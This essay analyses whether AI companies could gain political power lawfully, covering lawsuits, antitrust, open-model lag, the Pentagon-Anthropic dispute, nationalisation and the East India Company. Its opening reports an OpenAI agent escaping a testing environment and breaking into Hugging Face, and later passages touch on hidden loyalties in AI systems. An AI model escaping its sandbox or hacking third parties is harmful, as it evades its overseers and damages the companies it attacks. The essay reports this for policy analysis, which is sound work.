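A company trying to grow quickly may hurt people, and courts can hold it liable for that harm even if its growth is legal. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and of creating a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community in general. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits it made from the risky ones. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

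OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major developer has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet ruled on the accusations. Bonta had helped negotiate the safety conditions of October 2025, but the new structure did not prevent the break-in nine months later.

The case could still matter a great deal if insiders gain power lawfully, because Bonta does not need to prove a crime and a court order could apply directly to OpenAI's training and testing. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which gives outsiders some of the facts that whistleblowers would otherwise have to leak. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they blame on ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. The Florida Attorney General wants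 to hold Altman personally liable, which would weaken the protection executives usually get from acting through a company.

But each of these cases starts with an injury or a false statement. Public nuisance law is flexible enough that states have used it against makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed results, but those products made people ill. A ministry that can no longer replace its supplier has suffered no comparable injury, and a judge would probably attribute its dependence to its own purchasing decisions. Liability also falls most heavily on careless companies. A developer that tested its models well, told the truth and harmed nobody would have little to fear from these lawsuits, and might gain customers from competitors fighting them.

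### Changing what is lawful

Lawmakers can write new rules and apply them to a company that has broken none of the existing ones. How easily they could do so depends on where each rule comes from.

| Present rule | Where it comes from | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A monopoly won with a better product is legal | Antitrust statute | Congress |
| Competitors may lobby together | Antitrust statute and the right to petition | Congress, but only in part |
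| Companies may spend without limit on independent political messages | First Amendment | The Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment |
| Arranging a meeting is not an official act | Bribery statutes, read with constitutional concerns in mind | Congress, if it writes clearly |
| Federal law does not cover most later rewards to state and local officials | Bribery statute | Congress; states can pass their own bans |
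| Only shareholders can enforce a public benefit corporation's duties | Delaware statute | Delaware's legislature |

Ordinary legislation could therefore restrict most of the lawful path. Election spending is the important exception, because a company can use it against the legislators who would vote on the other restrictions. Delaware would also struggle to act alone, since a company that dislikes its rules can move its legal home to another state, as Tesla did in 2024.

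Congress has dismantled a lawful concentration of power before. In the early 1930s a few holding companies controlled most of America's private electricity supply through layers of subsidiaries. A 1935 law required regulators to reduce each group, with some exceptions, to a single connected system. The industry fought the bill hard, and Senate investigators found that it had sent Congress thousands of telegrams in the names of people who had not written them. Congress softened the bill but passed it, and in 1946 the Supreme Court rejected the companies' constitutional objections.

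The precedent is encouraging, but Congress acted after the collapse of Samuel Insull's utility empire had wiped out many small investors' savings and given the public a visible disaster to be angry about. Breaking up the groups also did not interrupt the electricity supply, because local utilities kept running their power stations under new owners. Congress could similarly move an AI company's datacenters to a separate owner, but it would be much harder to divide a single model that the army, the tax office and most large employers all relied on.

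## Would rival labs hold it back?

Congress would find it easier to break up an AI company if the army and the tax office could buy another company's model. Wiblin raised rivals as an obstacle to a coup, but even if a company never attempts one, its rivals will try to win its customers by offering something better or cheaper.

Competitors could stop one company from dominating the rest of the industry without stopping the industry as a whole from dominating the government. If a country had four equally strong developers, no single company would be dominant, but officials might still be unable to refuse anything that all four wanted.

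### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than several could. That is, C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of production and Q₁ + Q₂ = Q. Railways were once natural monopolies, because a second line between two towns doubled the cost of construction but not the traffic.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) respond to Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two legal scholars who think AI has the structure of a natural monopoly. Training a frontier model is very expensive (GPT-4 cost more than $100 million), but answering one more question is cheap, so a company's average cost falls as it gains users. Those users also generate data that the company can use to improve the model and attract more users. A small early lead could therefore grow until nobody could challenge it. Narechania and Sitaraman want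 the government to act before then, for example by regulating prices or funding competitors, partly because an established monopolist would fight regulation harder. In the ten-step example, too, confrontation became harder with every step the government let pass.

Goldstein and Salib agree that training a model costs a lot and running it costs little, but they compare the training cost with the size of the market. By one speculative estimate, GPT-5 cost $1 billion to train. OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025 and spent perhaps $5 billion running its models, so other companies could recover a similar investment.

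Their main argument is about fast-following, in which a company lets others pay for the most advanced model and releases a similar one a few months later. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, have estimated that training costs halve every eight months as methods improve. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. Capability also rises slowly with computing power. If, for illustration, performance grew with the tenth root of training computing power, doubling performance would take 1,024 times as much computing power, but a competitor with a tenth of the leader's would still reach 79 per cent of its performance.

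Goldstein and Salib's best example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its V3 model of late 2024 far outperformed GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and DeepSeek reported a training cost of just over $5 million. That figure excludes the research that made such cheap training possible. They reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's methods.

They also think user data matters less than it did. Until late 2024, progress came mainly from training on more and more human writing. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. A company gets ahead by designing good problems and virtual practice environments, which doesn't require many customers. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse,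 as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of ChatGPT became too flattering.

This looks like the weakest part of their case. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback, which would make having many users an advantage again. Goldstein and Salib concede that something similar could happen when models learn physical work, such as an electrician's, by watching and directing people.

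Their argument from the industry's history is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. It had money, datacenters and the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which its own researchers had just invented.

### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models are the best evidence on how quickly rivals catch up, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's help. Several groups have estimated how far these models trail closed ones, which people can use but not download.

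Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so Epoch can express the gap in points as well as months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, look only at hacking and related skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose data is private.

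| Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability of the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, in December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills of two recent open models | 4 to 7 months |
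| Barry | Cyber skills of the best open model in October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Open models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Kimi K3, an earlier model, was 95 days behind when it came out, by Raschka's measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought its benchmark scores probably overstated its ability and guessed it was six months behind.

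The lag has not clearly grown or shrunk. Most of the flagship open models Raschka lists, going back to 2024, were two to six months behind at release. Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in early 2026, but AISI's estimate for cyber skills fell from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

The leading closed models are much closer to one another. *The Epoch Brief* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch's index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied another Anthropic model on 166 points (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Within days, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it (Hong, 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

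A difference of a point or two on the index means little. In May, Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 at 158.2, with a plausible range of 155.4 to 165.8 that included its estimates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leader also depends on the task. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 was better at programming. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their benchmark but also thought it weak at software engineering. Goldstein and Salib expect such differences to keep several companies in business, because customers with different needs will pay for different models.

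These figures should reassure a government that worries about depending on one supplier. If either Anthropic or OpenAI made unacceptable demands, officials could buy a comparable model from the other. They could also run an open model on their own computers, which no developer could take away. But the best open model is Chinese, so an American defence official would probably have to choose Amazon Ergo, which is about six months behind. An agency that has built its software and procedures around one product may also need much longer than six months to switch, a delay that benchmarks don't measure.

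Running a model for a whole government also takes a lot of hardware. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) warn in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that open models may do little to spread power if people need capital to use or profit from them. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, so many other governments might have to rent foreign machines to run a model they downloaded for free.

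### A few months' lead in an intelligence explosion

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra accepts that the top companies have been within a few months of one another. But she argues that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could mean a far larger gap in ability. Society already needs AI to protect itself from AI, for example to find flaws in software before attackers do. If only one company's systems were good enough for this work, the police and the army would depend entirely on that company, and people might have to rely on its AI to protect them from that same AI.

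A rough calculation shows how quickly a gap could widen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Using METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag of open models at 4.4 months and the doubling time of closed models' task length at 5.5 months. If the follower repeats the leader's progress after a fixed delay, the ratio between their task lengths is

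R = 2^(L/D)

where L is the lag and D is the doubling time. With Mozilla's figures, the leader can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the follower can. The next table keeps the lag at 4.4 months and changes only the pace of progress.

| Doubling time | Leader's task length compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 5.5 months (Mozilla's estimate) | 1.74 times |
| 2 months | 4.6 times |
| 1 month | 21 times |
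| Half a month | About 450 times |

If the follower could do a task that takes a person eight hours, the leader could do one that takes about 14 hours at the present pace. With a doubling time of one month, the leader could do one that takes about 170 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Task length is not a measure of power, so the table doesn't show when a competitor stops being a useful check.

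Followers would speed up too, but later. Suppose the leader's doubling time falls from 5.5 months to one, and the follower's does the same 4.4 months later. Over those 4.4 months, the ratio of the leader's task length to the follower's rises from 1.74 to 21, and it stays there while both task lengths double every month. When the leader slows down again, perhaps because it runs short of chips, the follower takes 4.4 months to bring the ratio back to 1.74.

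A temporary lead of this kind would be more useful for a coup than for accumulating power lawfully. Plotters might need only a few weeks of superiority, whereas contracts, mergers and elections take months or years. A company seeking power lawfully would have to use its lead to gain something lasting, such as a long contract to run the army's security systems. It might also keep the lead longer if investors and chip makers abandoned its competitors.

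Fast-following could become harder at the same time. Some followers use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Mowshowitz called Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", and the AI Now Institute reported a widespread belief that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's o1. If a leader kept its best model private, followers could not distil it. Outsiders also might not notice how far ahead the leader was, because the published estimates cover only released models. Raschka cautions that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

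One response would be to keep several companies level. Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange, and that a closer race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in two legal requirements. Companies would have to let anyone buy access to any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and maintain internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise. A third party would have to verify that companies meet both requirements.

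The requirement to sell access would do more to restrain a company that gains power lawfully. Competitors, auditors and government departments could use the same systems as the company, and labs that are behind could learn from them. The company could still reserve most of its computing power for itself or set a price that few could pay, so the law would have to address both. The requirement would also put dangerous abilities on sale, including breaking into computer systems.

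Training models to obey the law would help much less against lawful accumulation of power. An AI that refused to take part in a coup would still draft lobbying papers, prepare bids for government contracts and look for companies to buy.

The argument that rival labs would stop one company from lawfully becoming dominant therefore holds as long as AI improves at roughly its present pace. It could fail in an intelligence explosion, particularly if the leading company stopped releasing its best models.

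### Powerful companies without a monopoly

An industry can be very powerful even if no company in it pulls ahead. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which world GDP grows by 10 per cent a year, from $110 trillion to $672 trillion by 2045. In it, four leading AI companies have automated about 6 per cent of the economy, and each takes in $10 trillion a year, around 15 times as much as Walmart does today. Fierce competition limits their profits to 1 per cent of revenue, or $100 billion each. Goldstein and Salib call these companies "immensely powerful" even though they have no monopoly power.

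The essay is about prices and innovation, so it doesn't discuss where that political power would come from. Wealth is an unlikely source, because together the four companies would earn about 0.06 per cent of world GDP. Even a heavy tax on their profits would raise little, and most of the gains would go to other businesses and to consumers, whom governments could tax instead. Hadshar's worry that governments will come to depend on taxes from AI companies would therefore be much weaker. Goldstein and Salib add that a supplier with few competitors, such as a chip manufacturer, might capture the gains.

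Dependence on the companies is a more likely source of power. In this scenario, AI systems would do $40 trillion worth of work a year. A government could probably replace any one of the four companies with the other three, but it could not replace all four, so it would think carefully before adopting a policy that hurt them all.

### What competitors have in common

Competing developers often rely on the same suppliers and investors. In 2025, the AI Now Institute described how Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to other developers and also invest in them. Microsoft was entitled to 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's own. A customer who switches developers may therefore still be paying the same cloud company. The markets for manufacturing advanced chips and for the machines that make them are even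 more concentrated.

Sharing investors does not put rival labs under a single owner. Goldstein and Salib point out that the big technology companies do not have outright control of the start-ups they have funded, and that Microsoft and OpenAI have quarrelled as often as they have cooperated. Google's chips also compete with Nvidia's, so concentration further up the supply chain may not last.

Whether competitors work together in politics depends on the proposal. If Congress required every agency to keep a second supplier, the largest company would lose business to the others, so they would have good reason to support the rule. A tax on all AI services would reduce everyone's sales, so no developer would gain much by supporting it. AI companies disagree about safety rules, and some have funded opposing political groups, but companies on both sides can still agree that the government should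 buy more AI.

Competition makes it hard for the industry to threaten a government. If one company refused to serve an agency until Congress repealed a tax, another could take over the contract, and if they all agreed to refuse, they might break antitrust law. The companies could still argue that the tax would make AI more expensive for every hospital and army unit. That argument would be true, and it would become more persuasive as more of them came to rely on AI.

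### Does competition speed up dependence?

Price competition encourages customers to use AI more. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads), while the more capable GPT-5 cost $1.25 later in 2025. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla says cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less than the most advanced ones.

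Lower prices make it worthwhile to automate work that people used to do more cheaply. AI Now expects the resulting growth in demand to outweigh any savings in computing power. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. After DeepSeek's release, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient.

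Competition makes officials less dependent on any one company, but it can make them dependent on the industry sooner, which partly reverses the argument from rivals. A monopolist would probably charge more and sell less, so a government would take longer to build its work around AI.

How much control this gives the industry depends on what officials buy. Every country depends on bread, but bakers don't dictate policy, because many people can bake. An agency that runs an open model on its own computers is similarly independent of AI developers, though it still needs chips and electricity. An agency that sends all its work to two or three closed services is much less independent.

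Rivals also give companies and governments a reason not to hold back. Coxon's colleagues feared a faster competitor, and the government in the Apex scenario feared China. Open models that trail by only three months strengthen the case against holding back alone, because someone else could soon offer what a cautious company or country had withheld.

The banking crisis of 2008 gives some idea of how a government treats a competitive industry it cannot do without. No American bank had a monopoly, but officials feared that the collapse of several would bring down the economy, so Congress authorised $700 billion for a rescue that many voters hated. Two years later, Congress passed strict new banking rules over the industry's objections. The banks' importance had protected them from failure but not from regulation. However, Congress acted only after a visible disaster, as it had against the electricity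 companies in 1935.

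## Would the state step in?

Skeptics are right that the state would probably win a confrontation with an AI company. But if the company were indispensable, officials who wanted to restrain it would have to weigh the harm that a confrontation could do, as they did with the banks in 2008, and they might decide not to act.

The state will stop a company only if officials notice what it is doing, want to stop it, have the means to do so and can bear the consequences.

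| Condition | In a coup | In lawful accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Officials notice | Probably, if the company raises an army or breaks into military systems; a hidden loyalty is harder to see | They see each contract, but may not see how much control the contracts add up to |
| They want to act | Yes, because they would lose power themselves | Some do, while others value the company's products or its tax payments |
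| They have the means | Yes, unless the company already controls the weapons | Yes, though many legal powers require a violation, and new powers require a vote |
| They can bear the cost | Yes, because losing to the plotters would be worse | At first, but less as dependence grows |

The main doubt about the state stopping a coup is whether officials would notice in time. When a company gains power lawfully, officials sign the contracts themselves, so the doubts are whether they would want to intervene and what they would lose by doing so. A general who likes the product and a finance minister who counts on the revenue both have reasons to leave the company alone, even if a competition official wants to break it up.

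### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government tried to force Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, to give way. The government's defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of the conflict is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies largely on undisputed facts.

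In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI can do with information about citizens when they wrote surveillance law.

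These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none would ever hold a veto over it, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept its terms. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing private industry, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

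Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he made the supply-chain designation formal under two laws. Specialists told Bloomberg that the government had never imposed such a penalty on an American company (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment*, 2026). It had previously used the designation for companies from rival countries, such as China's Huawei.

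### Two courts disagree

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair chance to respond. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, and argued mainly that it could not trust the company. Lin doubted that the government really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had sent Amodei a new contract draft in an email that said, "I think we are very close here."

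Lin struck down one designation, Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, explains that the judges disagreed about whether a company has to mean harm to count as a supply-chain risk. The law mentions sabotage, but it also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its use. The majority held that "deny" means decline to allow, whatever the reason. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)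 quotes her view that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted a month earlier.

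On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

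### How much does the dispute prove?

The government can hurt a leading developer. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic expected to lose at least half of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, if all the measures stayed in force. Those are its own estimates, and a company that is suing has reason to make the damage look large. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures she was reviewing, before they had their full effect. In November Anthropic completed what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever, so the dispute did not stop its growth.

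The fight also caused the government little disruption. The Treasury removed Claude within about a week, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at around the time of the ban. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because he had other suppliers, so the state's power over one developer depends partly on competition from others. Some officials still had to find out how much they relied on Claude. On 2 March, three days after Trump's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

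Even so, a company does not need the support of every department to keep working with the government, and a better product soon brought parts of it back to Anthropic. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at cybersecurity. Senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it, according to news reports. In September a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned".

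The dispute is weaker evidence about motive. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's refusal to allow two uses of Claude, not to the company's size or the number of agencies that used Claude. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, which sounds like a complaint about private control of public decisions. But a supplier has very little control if it cannot switch off its product and offers to help its customer leave.

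Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a better case for the Pentagon, arguing that the military faces real uncertainty if a supplier it relies on for critical missions reserves control over lawful uses. This would be a serious problem if nobody could replace the supplier. But the Pentagon responded by demanding full access from its suppliers, which does not make them easier to replace. A company that accepted "all lawful uses" and then took over the work of whole departments would never have had this dispute. Other developers may conclude that accepting the Pentagon's terms is the safest way to grow.

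### Becoming too big to fail

The state would find it much harder to confront a company whose troubles would spread to the rest of the economy. OpenAI raised the prospect of becoming such a company in November 2025, when its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for its investments. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout, and Sam Altman backed away from the idea.

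Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains more from the impression that the government would save it than it would from an actual rescue. Politicians who fear a stock-market crash will hesitate to withdraw their support for AI, and lenders will worry less about losing their money. OpenAI can create this impression and benefit from it without secrecy or threats. Its contracts with chip makers, established American companies and foreign governments strengthen the impression, because all of these partners might lobby for OpenAI's survival.

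Leicht doubts that the strategy would work in a crisis. The government rescued car makers in 2008 and 2009 because they employed many people in Michigan, a state that matters in elections. It rescued Lockheed in 1971 because the military needed its factories. OpenAI has comparatively few employees, mostly in California. If it failed, other companies could use its datacenters and hire its researchers. AI is also unpopular, so a bailout could hurt the politicians who approved it.

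These are good reasons to doubt that the state would rescue AI companies after a bubble, when AI has disappointed investors. They apply less well to a company that has succeeded. If a developer that operated the tax office's systems ran out of money, another company could buy its datacenters, but the tax office would still need its software to work without interruption. Leicht expects people to question AI's military value after a crash, but that value would be clear if the company had succeeded.

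Regulators can restrain a company without bankrupting it, as Congress did with the banks. But the company can warn that a new rule will delay its datacenters, frighten its lenders or let China get ahead, and officials may be unable to tell whether the warning is true. Each new deal also makes a confrontation more harmful, as in the ten-step example. The argument that the state would intervene therefore holds until officials can no longer do without the supplier, and then fails even though they keep all their legal powers.

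### Could the government take over a lab?

Officials who depend on a company could try to take control of it and keep its systems running. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, writing as jhallard, assumes that a determined government could find the legal authority to do so and asks what it would get.

An AI company would probably lose more of its value than a steel mill if it changed hands, because AI research has no reliable recipe and much of the knowledge about what works is only in researchers' heads. Many of the best researchers are already rich and care about the company's mission. They can also join a competitor at once, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Money alone is not enough to replace them. Meta offered researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, by early 2026, still had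 not caught up with the leading American developers.

In jhallard's invented scenario, the government first demands an existing model, which is out of date within months. It then gets the newest model, finds that the model refuses some military tasks, and compels the company to retrain it. Work slows, and three or four senior researchers leave. Investors become nervous, so the government guarantees the company's debts and asks for board seats and security clearances in return. The added bureaucracy slows research further, and the state ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

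The scenario is plausible, but its author chose every step, and Anthropic's real dispute with the government has already differed from it by not scaring off investors. But the Pentagon never carried out its threat to compel production, so nobody knows how Anthropic's researchers would have reacted.

A government also doesn't need to capture a lab intact to restrain it. If the aim is to stop a company from controlling public decisions, a takeover that ruins the company's lead achieves it. But the lab's fragility still matters, because officials who fear China, or whose own departments run on the company's models, will not want to damage the lab.

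Staff departures would matter less once AI systems did most of the research, but officials would have to check that those systems were following the government's instructions rather than those of the company that trained them. They might need a rival developer's models to help. If they could not get a reliable answer, they could still shut down the datacenters, which would stop the company but also cut off everyone who relied on it.

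### Would a public stake restrain the company?

Public ownership could in principle give the state influence without a confrontation. President Trump has talked about the government taking equity stakes in AI companies, Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a public stake of 50 per cent, and Altman has reportedly suggested 5 per cent. Congress had enacted none of these ideas by early December 2026. Anthropic has no class of stock reserved for the government.

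In August 2026, Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They proposed that public agencies similar to the national laboratories should develop the models under congressional oversight, while something like a water or electricity utility ran the datacenters. Researchers would earn civil-service pay, and those who disliked it could leave. By jhallard's account many would, but Schneier and Sanders care more about serving the public than about winning a race to superhuman AI.

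Their plan depends on the companies first failing in the financial markets, so the state would take over developers that had become too weak to threaten it. A company that had grown rich by making itself indispensable would never meet that condition, and Anthropic's share sale suggests that investors are far from rejecting Anthropic.

A minority stake raises a different problem because it would add to the share of the company's growth that the government already receives through tax. If a company pays the full federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, the government receives 21 cents of each dollar of profit. Altman's figure, a 5 per cent stake, would entitle it to a twentieth of the other 79 cents, raising the total to only about 25 cents. Sanders's figure, 50 per cent, would raise the total to about 60 cents, nearly triple what the government receives from tax alone. With a stake that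 large, a finance minister would have a strong reason to oppose any rule that made the company smaller.

A government that bought half of a company's shares might not control it, because control depends on the votes attached to those shares. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, so a government that bought half of the ordinary voting shares would have only about 25 per cent of the vote.

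The Trump administration made two deals in 2025 that separate profit from control. It took about 10 per cent of Intel, the chip maker, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions. The government gains if Intel grows, but has little say in how the company is run. At U.S. Steel it took a "golden share", which gives it no profits but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could allow vetoes of purchases of competitors or exclusive government contracts. It would restrain the company far better than a stake like the one in Intel, as long as whoever held the veto was willing to use it.

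If the state held a large stake in the company but no veto, the public's share of the profits would give officials a reason to protect the company from its critics rather than step in against it.

### The company that ruled Bengal

Britain once had to bring a very powerful company, the East India Company, back under public control. The company began in 1600 as a group of merchants with a royal charter. It took control of Bengal by force after a battle in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes there. Two years later the British government demanded a share, and the company agreed to pay £400,000 a year. Many members of Parliament owned its stock.

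A famine that began in Bengal in 1769 killed perhaps millions of people. Parliament passed its first major law on the East India Company's rule only after the company ran short of money in 1772 and asked for help. Leicht treats the company as an early example of a firm too big to fail, since its collapse would have damaged Britain's finances and its empire. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and helped it sell surplus tea in America, but also used the rescue to impose conditions.

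| Year | What Parliament did | Years after 1765 |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the company money and began to regulate its government in India | 8 |
| 1784 | Created a Board of Control to supervise its political and military decisions | 19 |
| 1813 | Ended most of its monopoly on trade with India | 48 |
| 1833 | Ended its remaining trade | 68 |
| 1858 | Transferred its territories to the Crown, after a large rebellion | 93 |

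Britain therefore took 19 years to bring the company under real supervision and almost a century to replace it. The first of those laws took eight years, about twice as long as ChatGPT has existed.

Britain's task in reining in the East India Company was harder in several ways than the American government's would be with an AI company. By the early nineteenth century the East India Company had an army of about 200,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's own, and letters between London and Bengal could take six months each way. The people it ruled could not vote for Parliament. An American AI company has no army, its main datacenters are within reach of the police, and many of the people it affects are voters. The American government should therefore be able to act much faster than Britain did.

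But Parliament had an advantage that Congress lacks, because the company's privileges expired every 20 years from 1793 and its opponents knew when they could next try to change the terms. The laws of 1813 and 1833 both came at a renewal. An AI developer needs no such charter, so it has no fixed date on which it must justify its position. Congress could create an equivalent by limiting how long a large government AI contract can run without its renewed approval.

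### Who holds the power afterwards?

State intervention might just move power from a company to the executive branch. Forethought worries about heads of state as well as company leaders, and a president who controlled a nationalised lab would have both the army and the lab's best models.

The dispute with Anthropic supports this worry. The government used its power to remove limits on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of its own citizens. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. CCIA warns that the September ruling could let the government use a law against foreign espionage to coerce American contractors. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic makes a similar point about companies that refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

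Hegseth's supporters can reply that voters chose the president, not Amodei. That is a strong reason for elected officials to make military decisions, but a weaker one for letting one of them decide, without a new law, which companies can keep selling to the government.

Britain had this argument too in 1783, when Charles James Fox proposed to put the East India Company under commissioners named by Parliament. Opponents objected that Fox's allies would gain control of the company's many well-paid jobs, and King George III persuaded the House of Lords to defeat the bill. The law that passed the next year divided control by letting ministers supervise the company's policy while the company kept most of the appointments.

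Congress could reduce a company's power without giving the president control of its models, either by requiring every agency to keep a second supplier or by splitting a dominant developer into competing firms. A takeover by executive order would give the president that control.

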